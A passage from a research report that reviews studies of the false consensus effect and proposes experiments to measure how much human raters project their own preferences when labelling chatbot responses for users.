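Here m is the share they expect on average. If every share is equally likely, the variance is 1/12 and m is 1/2, which gives 1/3 again. A rater who is already sure that the share lies between 45 and 55 per cent should let her own preference move her estimate by only about a third of a percentage point.

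This gap is also the correlation a person should expect between her own answer and a stranger's. As Dawes (1999) notes, everyone accepts that if most people do something, a given individual probably does it too. Correlation works in both directions, so an individual's behaviour is also evidence of what most people do. Dawes complains that psychologists call this inference a false consensus effect only when people draw it from their own behaviour.

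Christoph Vanberg's *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* gives an example in which everyone reasons correctly from their own preference, yet many are wrong about what the majority prefers. The model has two equally likely worlds. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of people prefer detailed answers in one world and 80 per cent prefer short answers in the other. Someone who prefers detailed answers should conclude that she is probably in the first world, and that a stranger shares her preference with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. Someone who prefers short answers should reach the same figure for short answers. In either world, the 20 per cent of people in the minority will wrongly expect most others to share their preference.

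Vanberg admits that this requires people's tastes to come from a common distribution that they don't know. He finds this plausible for a first encounter, such as tasting an unfamiliar food, because members of a species and a culture have much in common. People who keep finding themselves in the minority should eventually stop relying on their own reactions. He therefore predicts the effect will disappear when people face the same situation repeatedly and learn what others did.

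### When projecting improves accuracy

If one's own response is evidence, people who ignore it should predict less well. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested this by asking people to predict the attitudes of their spouse, of their average peer at graduate school, or of the average married American consumer. He then worked out how much weight each person should have put on their own attitudes, given what else they knew about the target.

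Although people generally expected a lot of agreement, 65 per cent of them would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes. The share who projected too much depended on the target. It was 16 per cent among those who predicted their peers, 24 per cent among those who predicted their spouses, and 63 per cent among those who predicted consumers. Hoch suggests that people do well to use their own attitudes partly because they have trouble working out what else they know about the target and using it consistently.

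How much weight a rater should give her own taste depends on what else she knows and how well she can use it. For example, a rater with a wrong stereotype of users might improve her labels by projecting more.

Krueger and Clement believe that people project too much, but they agree that some projection is useful. In their example, 70 per cent of people like actor A, 70 per cent like B, 30 per cent like C and 30 per cent like D. A man who likes A, B and C but not D is in the minority about C, but he doesn't know it. His best strategy is to assume that he is in the majority on all four.

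He can still rely too much on his own tastes. If he guesses that 80 per cent of people like each of actors A, B and C and that 20 per cent like D, he overestimates the popularity of every actor he likes and underestimates that of the one he dislikes. If he guesses 60 per cent and 40 per cent instead, he ranks the actors in the same order but no longer exaggerates the popularity of his own tastes overall. Krueger and Clement call this exaggeration the "truly false consensus effect". They measure it by the correlation between a person's own answers and the errors in their estimates, which is 0.66 for the 80/20 guesses and −0.17 for the 60/40 guesses. A positive correlation means that people overestimate what they agree with relative to what they reject.

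### Warnings, feedback and other people's answers

In their first experiment, Krueger and Clement asked 122 students at Brown University whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry" and "I have no fear of spiders". The students later estimated what percentage of American adults would agree with each one. Some students first read a warning that people who agree with a statement usually overestimate how many others do, and that people who disagree usually underestimate it. Some saw the true percentage after each estimate. Others got both the warning and the true percentages, or neither.

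On all 40 statements, the students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. The average gap was 12.7 points without help, 12.0 with the warning, 10.9 with feedback and 9.1 with both, but these differences were too small to rule out chance. The correlation between students' answers and their errors, which averaged 0.16, didn't fall either. Feedback did reduce the average error from about 22 points to 19, mainly because students learned to make less extreme guesses.

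This is good evidence that a warning does little. The feedback was a weaker test, because knowing the true percentage of people who like poetry barely helps a student estimate how many fear spiders. She still had only her own reaction to the next statement as evidence.

The experiment also gives some support to using one's own judgement as evidence. The students' estimates correlated only slightly with the true percentages (0.07), but the correlation fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. Projection therefore accounted for most of what little accuracy the estimates had.

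The students went wrong because they didn't know how typical they were. Those whose answers usually matched the majority should have projected more than those whose answers didn't, but both groups projected equally. The least typical students therefore made the most biased estimates.

In a second experiment, 97 students considered a single statement, "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", and learned how one other student had answered. A computer appeared to pick this student at random, but the researchers had arranged the answer. If each person is a sample of one, the other student's answer is exactly as good evidence as one's own. But a student's own answer changed the final estimates of agreement by 21 points, while the other student's answer changed them by less than 10. Students who agreed with the statement and learned that the other student disagreed estimated 59 per cent agreement.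 Those who disagreed and learned that the other student agreed estimated 47 per cent, although both groups had the same evidence of one yes and one no.

The same students correctly expected the other person to project. They thought someone who agreed would estimate about 66 per cent and someone who disagreed about 48 per cent, nearly the same gap as in their own estimates. They apparently recognised projection in other people without correcting for their own.

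The third experiment is the most direct test of the formula. Krueger and Clement described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked what percentage of the Stanford students had agreed to wear the sign. They then asked the students to imagine meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then 20, and to give a new estimate each time. The table shows the gap in estimates between students who would have worn the sign themselves and those who would not, alongside the gap the formula allows. The observed gap for three participants is calculated from the changes they report.

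| Participants who had agreed | Correct estimate if one would agree | Correct estimate if one would refuse | Correct gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 33 points | 20 points |
| 3 | 83% | 67% | 17 points | 17 points |
| 20 | 96% | 91% | 4 points | 15 points |

With no information, the students projected less than they should have. With three participants they were almost exactly right, but only because their gap had barely moved while the correct one had halved. By 20 participants, their gap was more than three times too large. (Krueger and Clement put the correct gap at 4.55 points, because they count the student's own choice as one of the 20 rather than as a twenty-first.)

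The students may not have started from total ignorance. If they began with firmer expectations, as if they had already seen two other people choose, that would explain the first gap of 20 points. But the gap after they saw 20 more people choose should still have been only 4 points.

A better objection is that people underuse evidence of every kind. After hearing about 20 participants who all agreed, even the students who would have worn the sign estimated only 67 per cent agreement. Another 97 students did the same task with blue and red chips from an urn, where their own preferences were irrelevant. After 20 blue chips in a row, they estimated that 84 per cent were blue, when the correct figure was 95. So the gap may have persisted partly because the students gave too little weight to other people's choices, rather than too much to their own.

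Krueger and Clement reply that people treat their own choice differently from other evidence. After drawing a single blue chip, three quarters of the students still estimated 50 per cent, as if one case were no evidence. Their own choice is also only one case, yet their estimates differed by 20 points depending on what they chose. If a rater gives the right weight to her own taste but too little to what she knows about users, her labels will still depend too much on her taste.

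These comparisons don't prove that people's choices cause their estimates, since someone who believes that most people would wear the sign may become more willing to wear it. Krueger and Clement looked for this effect in their third experiment. Of the students who chose after hearing about the 20 participants, 43 per cent would have worn the sign, compared with 31 per cent of those who chose beforehand. The difference could be due to chance, but it is large enough to leave the question open.

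### Real choices and payment

The 20 participants in that experiment were imaginary, and the students earned nothing for being accurate. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, Engelmann and Strobel (2000) used real participants and paid them for accurate predictions. Sixteen people at a time chose between two options and then predicted other people's choices. In half of the rounds, they learned what some of the others had chosen before making their predictions. *Opinions on the Tax Deductibility of Mortgages*, a later paper that summarises the design, reports that each person saw four choices and predicted the remaining 11.

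In those rounds the effect vanished, as Vanberg would predict. On average, people gave their own choice too little weight. This contradicts Krueger and Clement's second experiment, in which students gave themselves more than twice the weight of another person. It conflicts less with their third experiment, where the gap was also about right when students knew of three other people. Engelmann and Strobel's design could not show whether people would keep relying on themselves after seeing 20 others.

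Four years later, Engelmann and Strobel's *The False Consensus Effect* (2004) found a limit to their result. The effect was again absent when people had representative information in front of them, but it came back when retrieving that information took a small mental effort. People seem able to treat themselves as one case among several, but they often don't look for the other cases.

This may explain why the effect is so common outside the laboratory. In *False Consensus in Economic Agents*, Proto and Sgroi (2011) asked 154 students at the University of Warwick about themselves and about Warwick students in general. They offered a £5 bonus if a randomly selected answer was within 10 per cent of the truth. Even so, tall students gave higher estimates of other students' height than short students did, and the same pattern appeared for weight, happiness, politics and brand of mobile phone.

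The result for height is hard to defend as reasoning from a sample of one, because students see hundreds of other students and their own height should have almost no effect on their estimates. Proto and Sgroi suggest that people may mix mostly with others like themselves and then treat what they see as representative of the whole population. They would then be misjudging their sample rather than trusting themselves too much, and a rater whose colleagues share her taste could make the same mistake.

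Labelling work probably resembles these conditions more than Engelmann and Strobel's first experiment. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, for example, had to infer what the person who wrote a prompt wanted. They would have needed to recall what they knew about such people and apply it to two particular responses, whereas they had their own reaction as soon as they read the responses. This is an inference, because none of these experiments involved chatbot responses.

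### A rater who is not one of the users

Dawes's defence depends on the person making the estimate belonging to the group whose views are being estimated, as Stanford students did when they judged their fellow students. A contractor who labels responses for nurses, schoolchildren or users in another country is outside the group, so her own preference is weaker evidence of theirs.

The earlier formula can be adapted to show how much weaker. Suppose that the share of raters who prefer the detailed answer and the share of users who prefer it could each be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Let ρ be the correlation between these two shares, so that ρ is 1 if raters and users always have the same tastes and 0 if their tastes are unrelated. The covariance of the two shares takes the place of the variance:

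gap = (ρ/12) ÷ (1/4) = ρ/3

At ρ = 1 this is the familiar 33 points, and at 0.5 it is 17. At 0 a rater should ignore her own preference. When ρ is negative, as it might be when experts label for beginners, if she likes a response, that is a reason to think users will dislike it.

A rater's own preference is evidence about users only because it is evidence about raters in general. If she already knows that 80 per cent of raters prefer short answers, she learns nothing more about users from noticing that she does too.

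A constant difference between a rater's taste and the users' is easier to correct. Suppose a rater knows that she always likes answers to be briefer than users do, by about five points on the scale from −10 to +10. If her own judgement of a pair is −4, she should predict +1, and if it is +4, she should predict +9. Her predictions follow her own judgement closely but are accurate because she has corrected for the difference. A high projection weight w is therefore a bias only when her own judgement moves her prediction further than it should, given how closely her taste tracks the users' and what else she knows about them.

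People seem to project less onto groups they don't belong to. Krueger and Clement report that students in an earlier study by Krueger and Zeiger overprojected onto people in general and their own sex, but not onto the opposite sex. This fits Ames's proposal that people project mainly onto those who seem similar to themselves.

Using one's own judgement causes problems when a group seems to include the rater but consists mostly of people unlike her. Hoch's graduate students may have counted themselves among married American consumers, and most of those who made predictions about this group relied on themselves too much. The students at Brown were adults judging adults, but their answers matched the national sample's only weakly. In Krueger and Clement's sandwich-board experiment, participants from Brown and the University of Rhode Island likewise judged students at Stanford. If the two populations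 differ in their willingness to wear a sign, even the 4-point gap in the table is too generous.

The defence also assumes that the rater and the users are responding to the same thing. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports a larger false consensus effect for questions that leave more room for interpretation. People choose according to their own understanding of a question, then estimate other people's choices without considering that others may have understood it differently. "Which response is more helpful?" is open to several interpretations. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "quick to read" has a sample of one for users who interpret it that way, and no sample for users who take it to mean "thorough".

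Nearly any rater could count herself among "our users", particularly if she uses chatbots. In the invented case at the start of this report, 70 per cent of users prefer the detailed answer, but 80 per cent of raters' labels favour the short one. Suppose those labels are honest predictions, and each rater assumes she is a typical user and knows nothing else about the users. Then every rater has applied Dawes's argument correctly, but four out of five have picked the wrong answer.

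## Experiments that separate projection from real similarity

A rater's predictions can closely match her own preferences even if those preferences did not influence them. If she agrees with the users on 80 of 100 pairs of responses and predicts the users' choices perfectly, her predictions match her own choices on those 80 pairs. A colleague with the same tastes assumes that users agree with him, so his predictions match his own choices on all 100 pairs and are right on 80. Both raters' predictions correlate strongly with their own choices, but only the colleague has projected.

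The 20 pairs on which the raters disagree with the users are more informative. She predicts against her own taste on all of them, and he does so on none. Even there, a match between prediction and taste doesn't prove projection, because with only two options, every wrong prediction matches the rater's own choice, whatever caused the mistake. It helps to compare these mistakes with those on the other 80 pairs.

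| How the rater predicts | Wrong on the 80 shared pairs | Wrong on the other 20 | Predictions that match own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| With random mistakes | 8 (10%) | 2 (10%) | 74 |
| From own taste on half of the other 20 | 0 | 10 (50%) | 90 |
| Always from own taste | 0 | 20 (100%) | 100 |

Random mistakes are equally common on pairs where the rater agrees with the users and pairs where they disagree, while projection produces mistakes only where they disagree. But difficulty can produce the same pattern. When users are split almost evenly, a rater is more likely to be in the minority, and anyone is more likely to guess the majority wrong. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare raters who have different tastes but predict the same thing.

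### Recording three judgements on the same items

That takes three judgements of every pair: the rater's own judgement, her prediction of the users' judgement, and the target judgement, which the researcher has to collect from actual users. If many raters judge many pairs, the researcher can fit this model:

predicted = a + w × own + c × target + rater effect + item effect + error

Here w is the projection weight, c is how closely predictions follow what users actually think, and a is a constant. The rater effect accounts for raters who score everything high or low. The item effect accounts for pairs that mislead all raters in the same direction, perhaps because one response looks more polished than it is. In the earlier example, a rater at −4 predicted +1 for users at +6. If a is 0 and w and c are both 0.5, the model gives 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 6 = +1.

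A researcher who left out the target and the item effect would find projection almost everywhere. If one response in a pair is full of obvious mistakes, raters dislike it and correctly expect users to dislike it too. Across many such pairs, raters' own judgements correlate with their predictions of users' judgements even if w is zero.

The researcher cannot estimate c if the model has a separate constant for every pair. All the raters are predicting the same users, so the target judgement of a pair is the same number for every rater, and the pair's constant absorbs it. The researcher can still estimate w, because raters differ in their own judgement of the same pair. To estimate c as well, the researcher can treat the constants as random variation around an average, or ask raters to predict more than one group of users.

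### Comparing raters on a single pair

The same idea works without a statistical model. Suppose 40 raters judge a short response, A, and a detailed one, B, and 20 prefer each. Of the 20 who prefer A, 14 (70 per cent) predict that most users prefer A. Of the 20 who prefer B, only six (30 per cent) predict this, a gap of 40 percentage points. Both groups are predicting the preferences of the same users, so real similarity between raters and users can't explain the gap. The comparison works even if the researcher never finds out what the users think. Ross and colleagues made it with the sandwich boards.

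With only 40 raters, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 12 to 68 points. Averaging over many pairs narrows the interval, but one rater's answers are not independent, so 40 raters judging 50 pairs each provide less information than 2,000 raters judging one pair each.

The gap between the two groups' estimates can also vary a lot from item to item, as it did among Krueger and Clement's 40 statements. For "I certainly feel useless at times", students who agreed estimated 64 per cent agreement and the others 41 per cent. The true figure, from the personality test's manual, was 36 per cent. Both estimates were too high, so part of the error was unrelated to the students' own answers, but the 23-point gap was related to them. For "I am easily awakened by noise", the gap was less than one point. Only 19 of the 40 gaps were statistically significant on their own. A study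 of only one or two statements could therefore have found a large gap or almost none.

The two groups of raters may still differ in more than taste. Those who prefer A may know more people who prefer A, or they may have interpreted the responses differently, a problem described in *Differential construal and the false consensus effect*. A researcher can reduce differences in interpretation by telling raters why the user wanted the answer and asking them afterwards how they understood the question.

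### How much weight would have predicted best

A gap of 40 points doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly, because the right gap depends on what the raters knew. By the Bayesian calculation, the gap for these yes-or-no predictions should be 100 points if raters know only their own preference, and almost zero if they have all watched the same 20 users choose. The observed 40 points could therefore be too little projection or far too much.

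The researcher therefore needs to estimate how much weight a rater should have given her own judgement to make her predictions as accurate as possible, as Hoch did for people who made predictions about spouses, peers and consumers. Suppose a rater predicts which response users prefer in each of 100 pairs. Her own taste matches the users' on 80 pairs, and a rule of thumb that users like bullet points is right on 65. Her taste and the rule conflict on 35 pairs, of which her taste is right on 25 and the rule on 10. If she follows her taste on all 35, she projects as much as possible and gets 80 pairs right, compared with 65 if she follows the rule. With a different group of users, the rule might be right on 25 of the 35, and she would then get 15 fewer pairs right by following her taste than by following the rule.

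For numerical predictions, researchers can use Krueger and Clement's test, which correlates people's own answers with their prediction errors. If a rater has used her own judgement as well as possible, her errors should be unrelated to it, because she could have used any remaining pattern to improve her predictions. A positive correlation means she relied on her own judgement too much, and a negative correlation means she relied on it too little.

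The students' own answers had an average correlation of 0.35 with their estimates but only 0.16 with the errors in those estimates. Some of the 0.35 reflected real similarity, since the students' answers also had a correlation of 0.18 with the true percentages.

This test can't replace an estimate of w. If a student predicts 50 per cent every time, her own answers don't influence her predictions, so w is zero. But she underestimates the common attitudes, which she is more likely to hold, and overestimates the rare ones, so her errors are negatively correlated with her answers. This correlation correctly shows that she should have used her own answers more, but a researcher who looked only at the errors might conclude that she was deliberately contrasting herself with other people.

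### Changing the rater's own judgement

All of these comparisons rely on existing differences between raters. To show that a rater's own judgement causes her prediction, an experimenter has to change the judgement and see whether the prediction changes too. *Conditional Projection* (Orhun and Urminsky, 2013), a consumer research paper, is a good model. It started with differences between people, then looked at changes within the same person, and finally changed people's judgements experimentally.

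Orhun and Urminsky studied how people estimate how much someone else likes each option when they already know which one that person chose. In 2008, for example, an Obama supporter knew that a McCain supporter preferred McCain, but not how strongly he disliked Obama. Orhun and Urminsky predicted that she would guess based on her own feelings about McCain, the candidate she had rejected, which they call conditional projection. If she thought fairly well of McCain, she would assume that McCain supporters thought fairly well of Obama.

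The table shows how much people's estimates rose for each extra point in their own rating of the corresponding option, with their rating of the other option held constant. The voters rated the candidates, and the people in the last column rated two black-and-white posters.

| What people estimated | Students (72) | Voters before a debate (351) | Same voters afterwards (153) | Posters (123) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
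| How people with the same choice rate their chosen option | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| How people with the same choice rate their rejected option | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| How people with the opposite choice rate their chosen option | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| How people with the opposite choice rate their rejected option | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

All 16 figures are positive, although the students' 0.17 for the opposite side's chosen candidate could be due to chance. The students were all Obama supporters and all estimated the same groups, so the target judgements were the same for each of them, as in the comparison of raters on a single pair. People's estimates of the opposite side did not follow their own rating of the same option, except in the survey before the debate, where voters who thought better of the rival candidate also expected his supporters to rate him higher.

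Some of these results could come from people who rate everything generously. Orhun and Urminsky therefore looked at changes in the 153 voters who answered both surveys, about a week apart. None of them switched candidates, but their ratings changed by about one point on average. Voters whose rating of their own candidate rose by one point raised their estimates of how each side rated its own candidate by 0.26. For the rejected candidate, the increase was 0.32 for the voter's own side and 0.13 for the other side, though the smaller figure could be due to chance.

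A fixed habit, such as a liking for high numbers, can't explain changes within one person, but news can. The first presidential debate took place between the surveys, and a voter who thought her candidate had done well could reasonably expect others to have noticed.

To remove that explanation, Orhun and Urminsky gave 89 students two similar postcards of their campus and told half of them they would have to list two reasons for their choice. The students who expected to give reasons rated the postcard they rejected at 4.11 out of 7, compared with 4.80 among the rest. Ratings of the chosen postcard did not differ reliably between the two groups. All the students then estimated the ratings of other students who had not had to give reasons.

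The estimates moved in the same direction as the students' own ratings. Students in the reasons group thought that people with the same choice would rate the rejected postcard at 3.69, compared with 4.18 in the other group. They thought that people with the opposite choice would rate their rejected postcard at 3.80, compared with 4.32. Estimates for chosen postcards hardly differed. Dividing each change in the estimates by the 0.69-point change in the students' own ratings gives a projection weight of about 0.7 for people with the same choice and 0.75 for people with the opposite choice. Both figures are imprecise because the sample had only 89 students.

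This calculation assumes that the request for reasons affected the estimates only through the students' own ratings. Looking for reasons could also have taught them something about the postcards, for example that one had dull colours, and they might have expected others to see this too. That would explain lower estimates for people with the same choice. It doesn't easily explain the estimates for people with the opposite choice, because those people rejected the postcard the student liked. A student might still have concluded that the postcards differed more than they first seemed to, so everyone would have a stronger preference.

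Orhun and Urminsky also changed people's ratings of the option they chose, in an online experiment with 64 people and two cameras. Both groups saw a picture, a brand name and a price, but one group also saw 19 blank rows for technical details that would come later. The blank rows lowered people's rating of the camera they chose from 6.0 to 5.3, and their estimate of how much people who chose the other camera liked theirs from 6.1 to 5.6. This time, the figures for the rejected cameras stayed about the same. Together with the postcard results, this is good evidence that people's own judgements influence their predictions about others, at least for simple consumer products. Orhun and Urminsky explicitly leave open whether this influence is a bias.

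Their results also show a weakness in using a single score from −10 to +10 for a pair of responses. Suppose two raters know that a user prefers the detailed answer, but both prefer the short one. The first rater gives a score of −8 and assumes that the user feels just as strongly the other way, at +8. The second gives −2 and predicts +2. Both have projected the strength of their own preference onto the user, but a regression of their predictions on their own scores would give a weight of −1. Separate ratings of the two responses would reveal the projection.

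Asking raters how they made their predictions would probably not reveal projection. When participants in the poster study explained their estimates for people who had made the same choice as them, 79 per cent of the explanations did not mention the participant's own preferences or how they had decided. For people who had made the opposite choice, the figure was 85 per cent. Most participants wrote about the posters and what others tend to like, although their estimates followed their own ratings.

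### Changing the target, the order, the time or the pay

An experimenter can also keep the rater's own judgement fixed and change how much reason she has to rely on it, for example by varying how similar the target seems to her. Orhun and Urminsky describe three theories that all predict projection onto people's own group but disagree about outsiders. If people want to set themselves apart from outsiders, w for outsiders should be negative. If they treat their own judgement as weaker evidence about outsiders, w should be positive but smaller than for their own group. If they use their own judgement only to predict people like them, w should be zero. In most of Orhun and Urminsky's comparisons, people projected onto those who made the opposite choice, but less than onto those who made the same choice.

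For preference labels, it would be best to change how similar the users seem to the rater without changing the users. Suppose the researcher has recorded the choices of users who are both nurses and keen cyclists. Raters who cycle but have never worked in a hospital could predict those choices after reading either that the users are nurses or that they are cyclists. Both descriptions are true and the target judgements are identical, so a higher w for "cyclists" would show that feeling similar to the users affects the raters' predictions. It wouldn't show that the raters were wrong to respond to that feeling. If what people want from a chatbot depends more on their hobbies than on their jobs, a rater who cycles should rely more on her own judgement when she reads that the users are cyclists.

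The order of the questions is easier to vary. Half the raters can give their own judgement before their prediction, and the other half afterwards. If w is higher when raters judge for themselves first, the first question may have brought their own taste to mind, or they may be trying to look consistent. There is little evidence so far that judging first has this effect. Krueger and Clement mention earlier research in which the false consensus effect was smaller when people gave their own answers first. In their own sandwich-board experiment, the order made no detectable difference to the estimates. Orhun and Urminsky found the false consensus effect even when 159 video game players estimated the popularity of two consoles before choosing one. Those who then chose the PlayStation 3 had estimated its share about 16 points higher than the others did.

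If adjusting away from one's own view takes effort, time pressure should increase w. But hurried raters also read less carefully, so the researcher has to look at c as well as w. Suppose unhurried raters have a w of 0.3 and a c of 0.6. If hurrying them changes w to 0.5 and c to 0.3, their own taste has replaced some of their knowledge of the users, as the adjustment theory predicts. If w falls to 0.2 and c to 0.3, they are probably just guessing more. A sensible design lets raters read both responses at their own pace and starts the clock only when they see the prediction question.

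Paying raters for accuracy tests whether they could estimate better but don't make the effort. Orhun and Urminsky offered their 72 students up to $8 for accurate estimates and still found projection. The students' figures in the table are mostly lower than those of the unpaid voters, but the two groups also differed in age, in the scale they used and in how they gave their estimates, so this isn't evidence that payment reduces projection. Only randomly assigning raters to paid and unpaid groups would show whether it does. Engelmann and Strobel's results depended on how easily people could see what others had chosen, so it would be worth varying both payment and access to that information in the same experiment.

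The bonus has to depend on what users actually prefer. If a developer instead pays raters for agreeing with each other, and most raters like short answers, a rater earns more by predicting her colleagues' taste than the users'. Payment might also increase w if it leads a rater with an inaccurate stereotype of users to trust her own reaction instead.

### Other explanations for a positive weight

Raters may make their answers to the two questions consistent. Someone who has just called the shorter response better may feel awkward saying a minute later that users would disagree. Varying the order of the questions doesn't rule this out, because a rater can match her second answer to her first in either order. Asking the questions a week apart is a better precaution, since few people will remember their answers for 60 pairs of responses.

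Raters' habits in using the scale can also look like projection. If some raters add two points to everything, including their predictions, their own and predicted scores will both be higher than other people's on every item. The rater effect in the model removes a constant difference like this. It doesn't help with raters who use the ends of the scale when others stay near the middle, because their scores are more spread out instead of uniformly higher. Dividing each rater's scores by their standard deviation corrects most of that. Orhun and Urminsky also argue that a habit of giving high scores should raise a person's estimates for every option, but in their studies each estimate depended mostly on the person's own rating of that option.

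Error in measuring a rater's own judgement usually makes projection look weaker than it is. If she was tired or misread a response, her recorded score contains noise that did not influence a prediction she made on another day. The estimated weight w is then the true weight multiplied by the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the differences between raters that reflects real differences in their judgement. With a true w of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.6, the researcher would find 0.3. She can estimate the reliability by asking raters for the same judgements twice, some days apart, and then divide 0.3 by 0.6 to recover the true weight.

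If raters answer both questions in the same session, noise can also inflate w. A rater who misses a dangerous mistake in a response will rate it too highly and predict that users will like it. Her own judgement hasn't necessarily influenced her prediction, since one careless reading could have caused both.

In another experiment, Orhun and Urminsky asked 274 people about two cameras, first with full technical details and a week later without them. On average, people's ratings of the camera they had rejected fell by 0.21 points. Their estimates of how others rated their rejected camera fell by 0.27 points for people with the same choice and 0.21 for people with the opposite choice. Dividing the fall in estimates by the fall in ratings gives weights of about 1.3 and 1.0. But when Orhun and Urminsky related the two changes within each person, the weights were only 0.33 and 0.26. Noise in individual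 ratings may have made the smaller weights too low, or the missing details may have lowered the estimates directly, which would make the larger weights too high. No group saw the details both times, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Finally, the rater's prediction about others may influence the rater's own judgement, which Krueger and Clement could not rule out with the sandwich boards. Economists face the same ambiguity when people's choices correlate with their beliefs about others. Vanberg notes that researchers have taken such correlations as evidence of a causal link between beliefs and behaviour, but the false consensus effect could also explain them.

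Orhun and Urminsky used their posters to test whether beliefs about other people's ratings change a person's own. They asked 88 people to choose between two posters, then showed them ratings from people who had chosen the other one. Some participants saw that those people had rated their own choice 7 out of 7 on average, and others saw an average of 5. The figures changed what participants expected of a typical person with the opposite choice, but not their own ratings of the posters. This result may not apply to a rater who has spent months reading guidelines on what users want, because her taste may have changed to fit them. Researchers should ideally measure her taste before she sees any guidelines.

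### A protocol for preference labels

A developer could combine these methods in a moderately sized study. The following proposal uses 120 raters and 60 pairs of responses to questions about sleep. These numbers are starting points that the developer should check in a pilot study.

1. **Choose the pairs.** Both responses in each pair should be accurate, and they should differ in ways that people plausibly disagree about, such as length, warmth or format. If one response is plainly worse, everyone will agree and the pair can't reveal projection.
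2. **Measure the target judgement.** At least 100 people who actually use chatbots for advice about sleep judge each pair. They rate both responses from 0 to 10 and choose the one they prefer. With 100 users, a share near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points.
3. **Measure own and predicted judgements for 40 of the pairs.** In one session, raters give the same ratings and choices for themselves. In another, at least a week away, they predict the users' average ratings and the percentage who prefer each response. Half the raters start with the predictions. All of them repeat their own ratings of ten pairs in a short third session, so that the researchers can estimate reliability.
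4. **Change own judgements on the other 20 pairs.** For a random half of these, the rater learns in advance that she will have to give two reasons for her choice. She rates both responses and then predicts the ratings of users who did not have to give reasons. Here the own judgement and the prediction have to come in the same session, because the change may not last a week.
5. **Pay for accuracy.** A random half of the raters earn a bonus that depends on how close their predictions are to the users' recorded judgements.
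6. **Collect ordinary labels.** In a separate session, the raters also label the first 40 pairs under the developer's usual instructions.

Asking for reasons has already worked for Orhun and Urminsky, but it mainly changes how strongly people prefer one option. To reverse some preferences, a developer could have half the raters use the responses to find a single fact, which should make them like short answers more. These raters would have to know that the users had no such task. Time pressure and apparent similarity are better left to a later study, since 120 raters are too few for that many groups.

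Researchers should write down their analysis before seeing the data, particularly any comparison between types of rater. In 2014, Stern, West and Schmitt reported that liberals underestimated agreement within their own group, while moderates and conservatives overestimated it. *A Replication of Stern, West, and Schmitt (2014) Indicates Less False Consensus* describes a preregistered replication with 1,005 people, in which all three groups overestimated their agreement, though liberals did so least. A developer who acted on the first result would have corrected liberal raters in the wrong direction.

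For the first 40 pairs, the model gives an estimate of w, and the raters' errors show whether they gave their own judgement too much weight. For the other 20, dividing the change in predictions by the change in own ratings gives a second estimate of w that doesn't depend on who the raters are. The combinations would mean different things:

| w among raters who differ | w after the experimental change | Errors | Likely explanation |
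|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | Unrelated to own judgement | No projection, and no useful evidence ignored |
| Positive | Near zero | Any pattern | Different information, scale use, or tastes that follow beliefs about users |
| Positive | Positive | Unrelated to own judgement | Projection of about the right size |
| Positive | Positive | Too high for responses the rater likes | Too much projection |
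| Positive | Positive | Too low for responses the rater likes | Some projection, but more would help |

A developer can check whether projection matters for training by looking at a rater's ordinary labels on pairs where she prefers one response but predicts that users prefer the other. Suppose one rater has 12 such pairs. If her ordinary labels match her own preference on ten of them, she can tell her taste from the users' but reports her own under the usual instructions, so the developer should rewrite the question. If her labels match her predictions on ten of the 12 instead, she is already trying to answer for the users, and any projection in her predictions will end up in the labels.

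## What happens when annotators label on behalf of other people

Several research teams have asked annotators to judge texts as someone else would. Their tasks involve moral rules, emotions, and toxic or offensive comments, so applying the findings to choices between chatbot responses is an inference. A full test for projection needs each annotator's own judgement, her prediction, and the judgement she was trying to predict, but most of these teams recorded only one or two of the three.

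### Estimates with nothing to check them against

*Social Chemistry 101*, a dataset that Forbes and colleagues published in 2020, contains about 292,000 short rules of everyday morality. One rule is that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Crowd workers wrote the rules and labelled them. For one of the labels, they estimated how many people would agree with the rule, on a five-step scale from almost nobody to almost everybody.

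This label is the annotator's prediction of how many people agree with the rule, although it looks like a fact about the rule. A model trained on it learns what annotators think other people believe. Forbes and colleagues did not survey the public to find out how many people actually agree, and their labelling scheme has no question about whether the annotator agrees.

Suppose a light sleeper estimates that nearly everyone accepts the blender rule, and a man who gets up at half past four estimates that half of people do. They may be projecting, or the man may work with other early risers and be right about the people he knows. The two annotators may also have had different populations in mind, because "people" is vague.

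A researcher could also ask annotators, "Do you agree with this rule?", and compare the estimates made by those who agree with those made by the rest, as Ross and colleagues did with the sandwich boards. To check the estimates' accuracy, the researcher could survey the public about a few hundred of the rules.

### Guessing what an author felt

Emotion labels have a clearer target, because the person who wrote a post can say what she meant to express. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 American social media users to submit posts they had written in the past year. The users labelled their own posts, 729 in total, choosing as many as they liked from 27 emotions or "neutral".

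For each post, six other people then chose the emotions they thought the author had expressed. Three of them, the in-group, shared the author's age group, gender and race. The other three, the out-group, differed from the author on at least two of these. Li and colleagues also gave the posts to five language models with matching instructions, and took a majority vote within each group of annotators and among the models.

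They scored the votes on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the chosen emotions that the author had also chosen, and recall is the share of the author's emotions that the annotators found. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect score is 1. The table shows averages across the emotions.

| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Out-group | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
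| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Both groups of people did badly. On at least half of the posts, the out-group's majority vote included none of the emotions the author had chosen. This is partly because an emotion counted only if two of three people picked it from a long list. When Li and colleagues scored annotators individually, the average F1 was 0.30 for the in-group and 0.28 for the out-group, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

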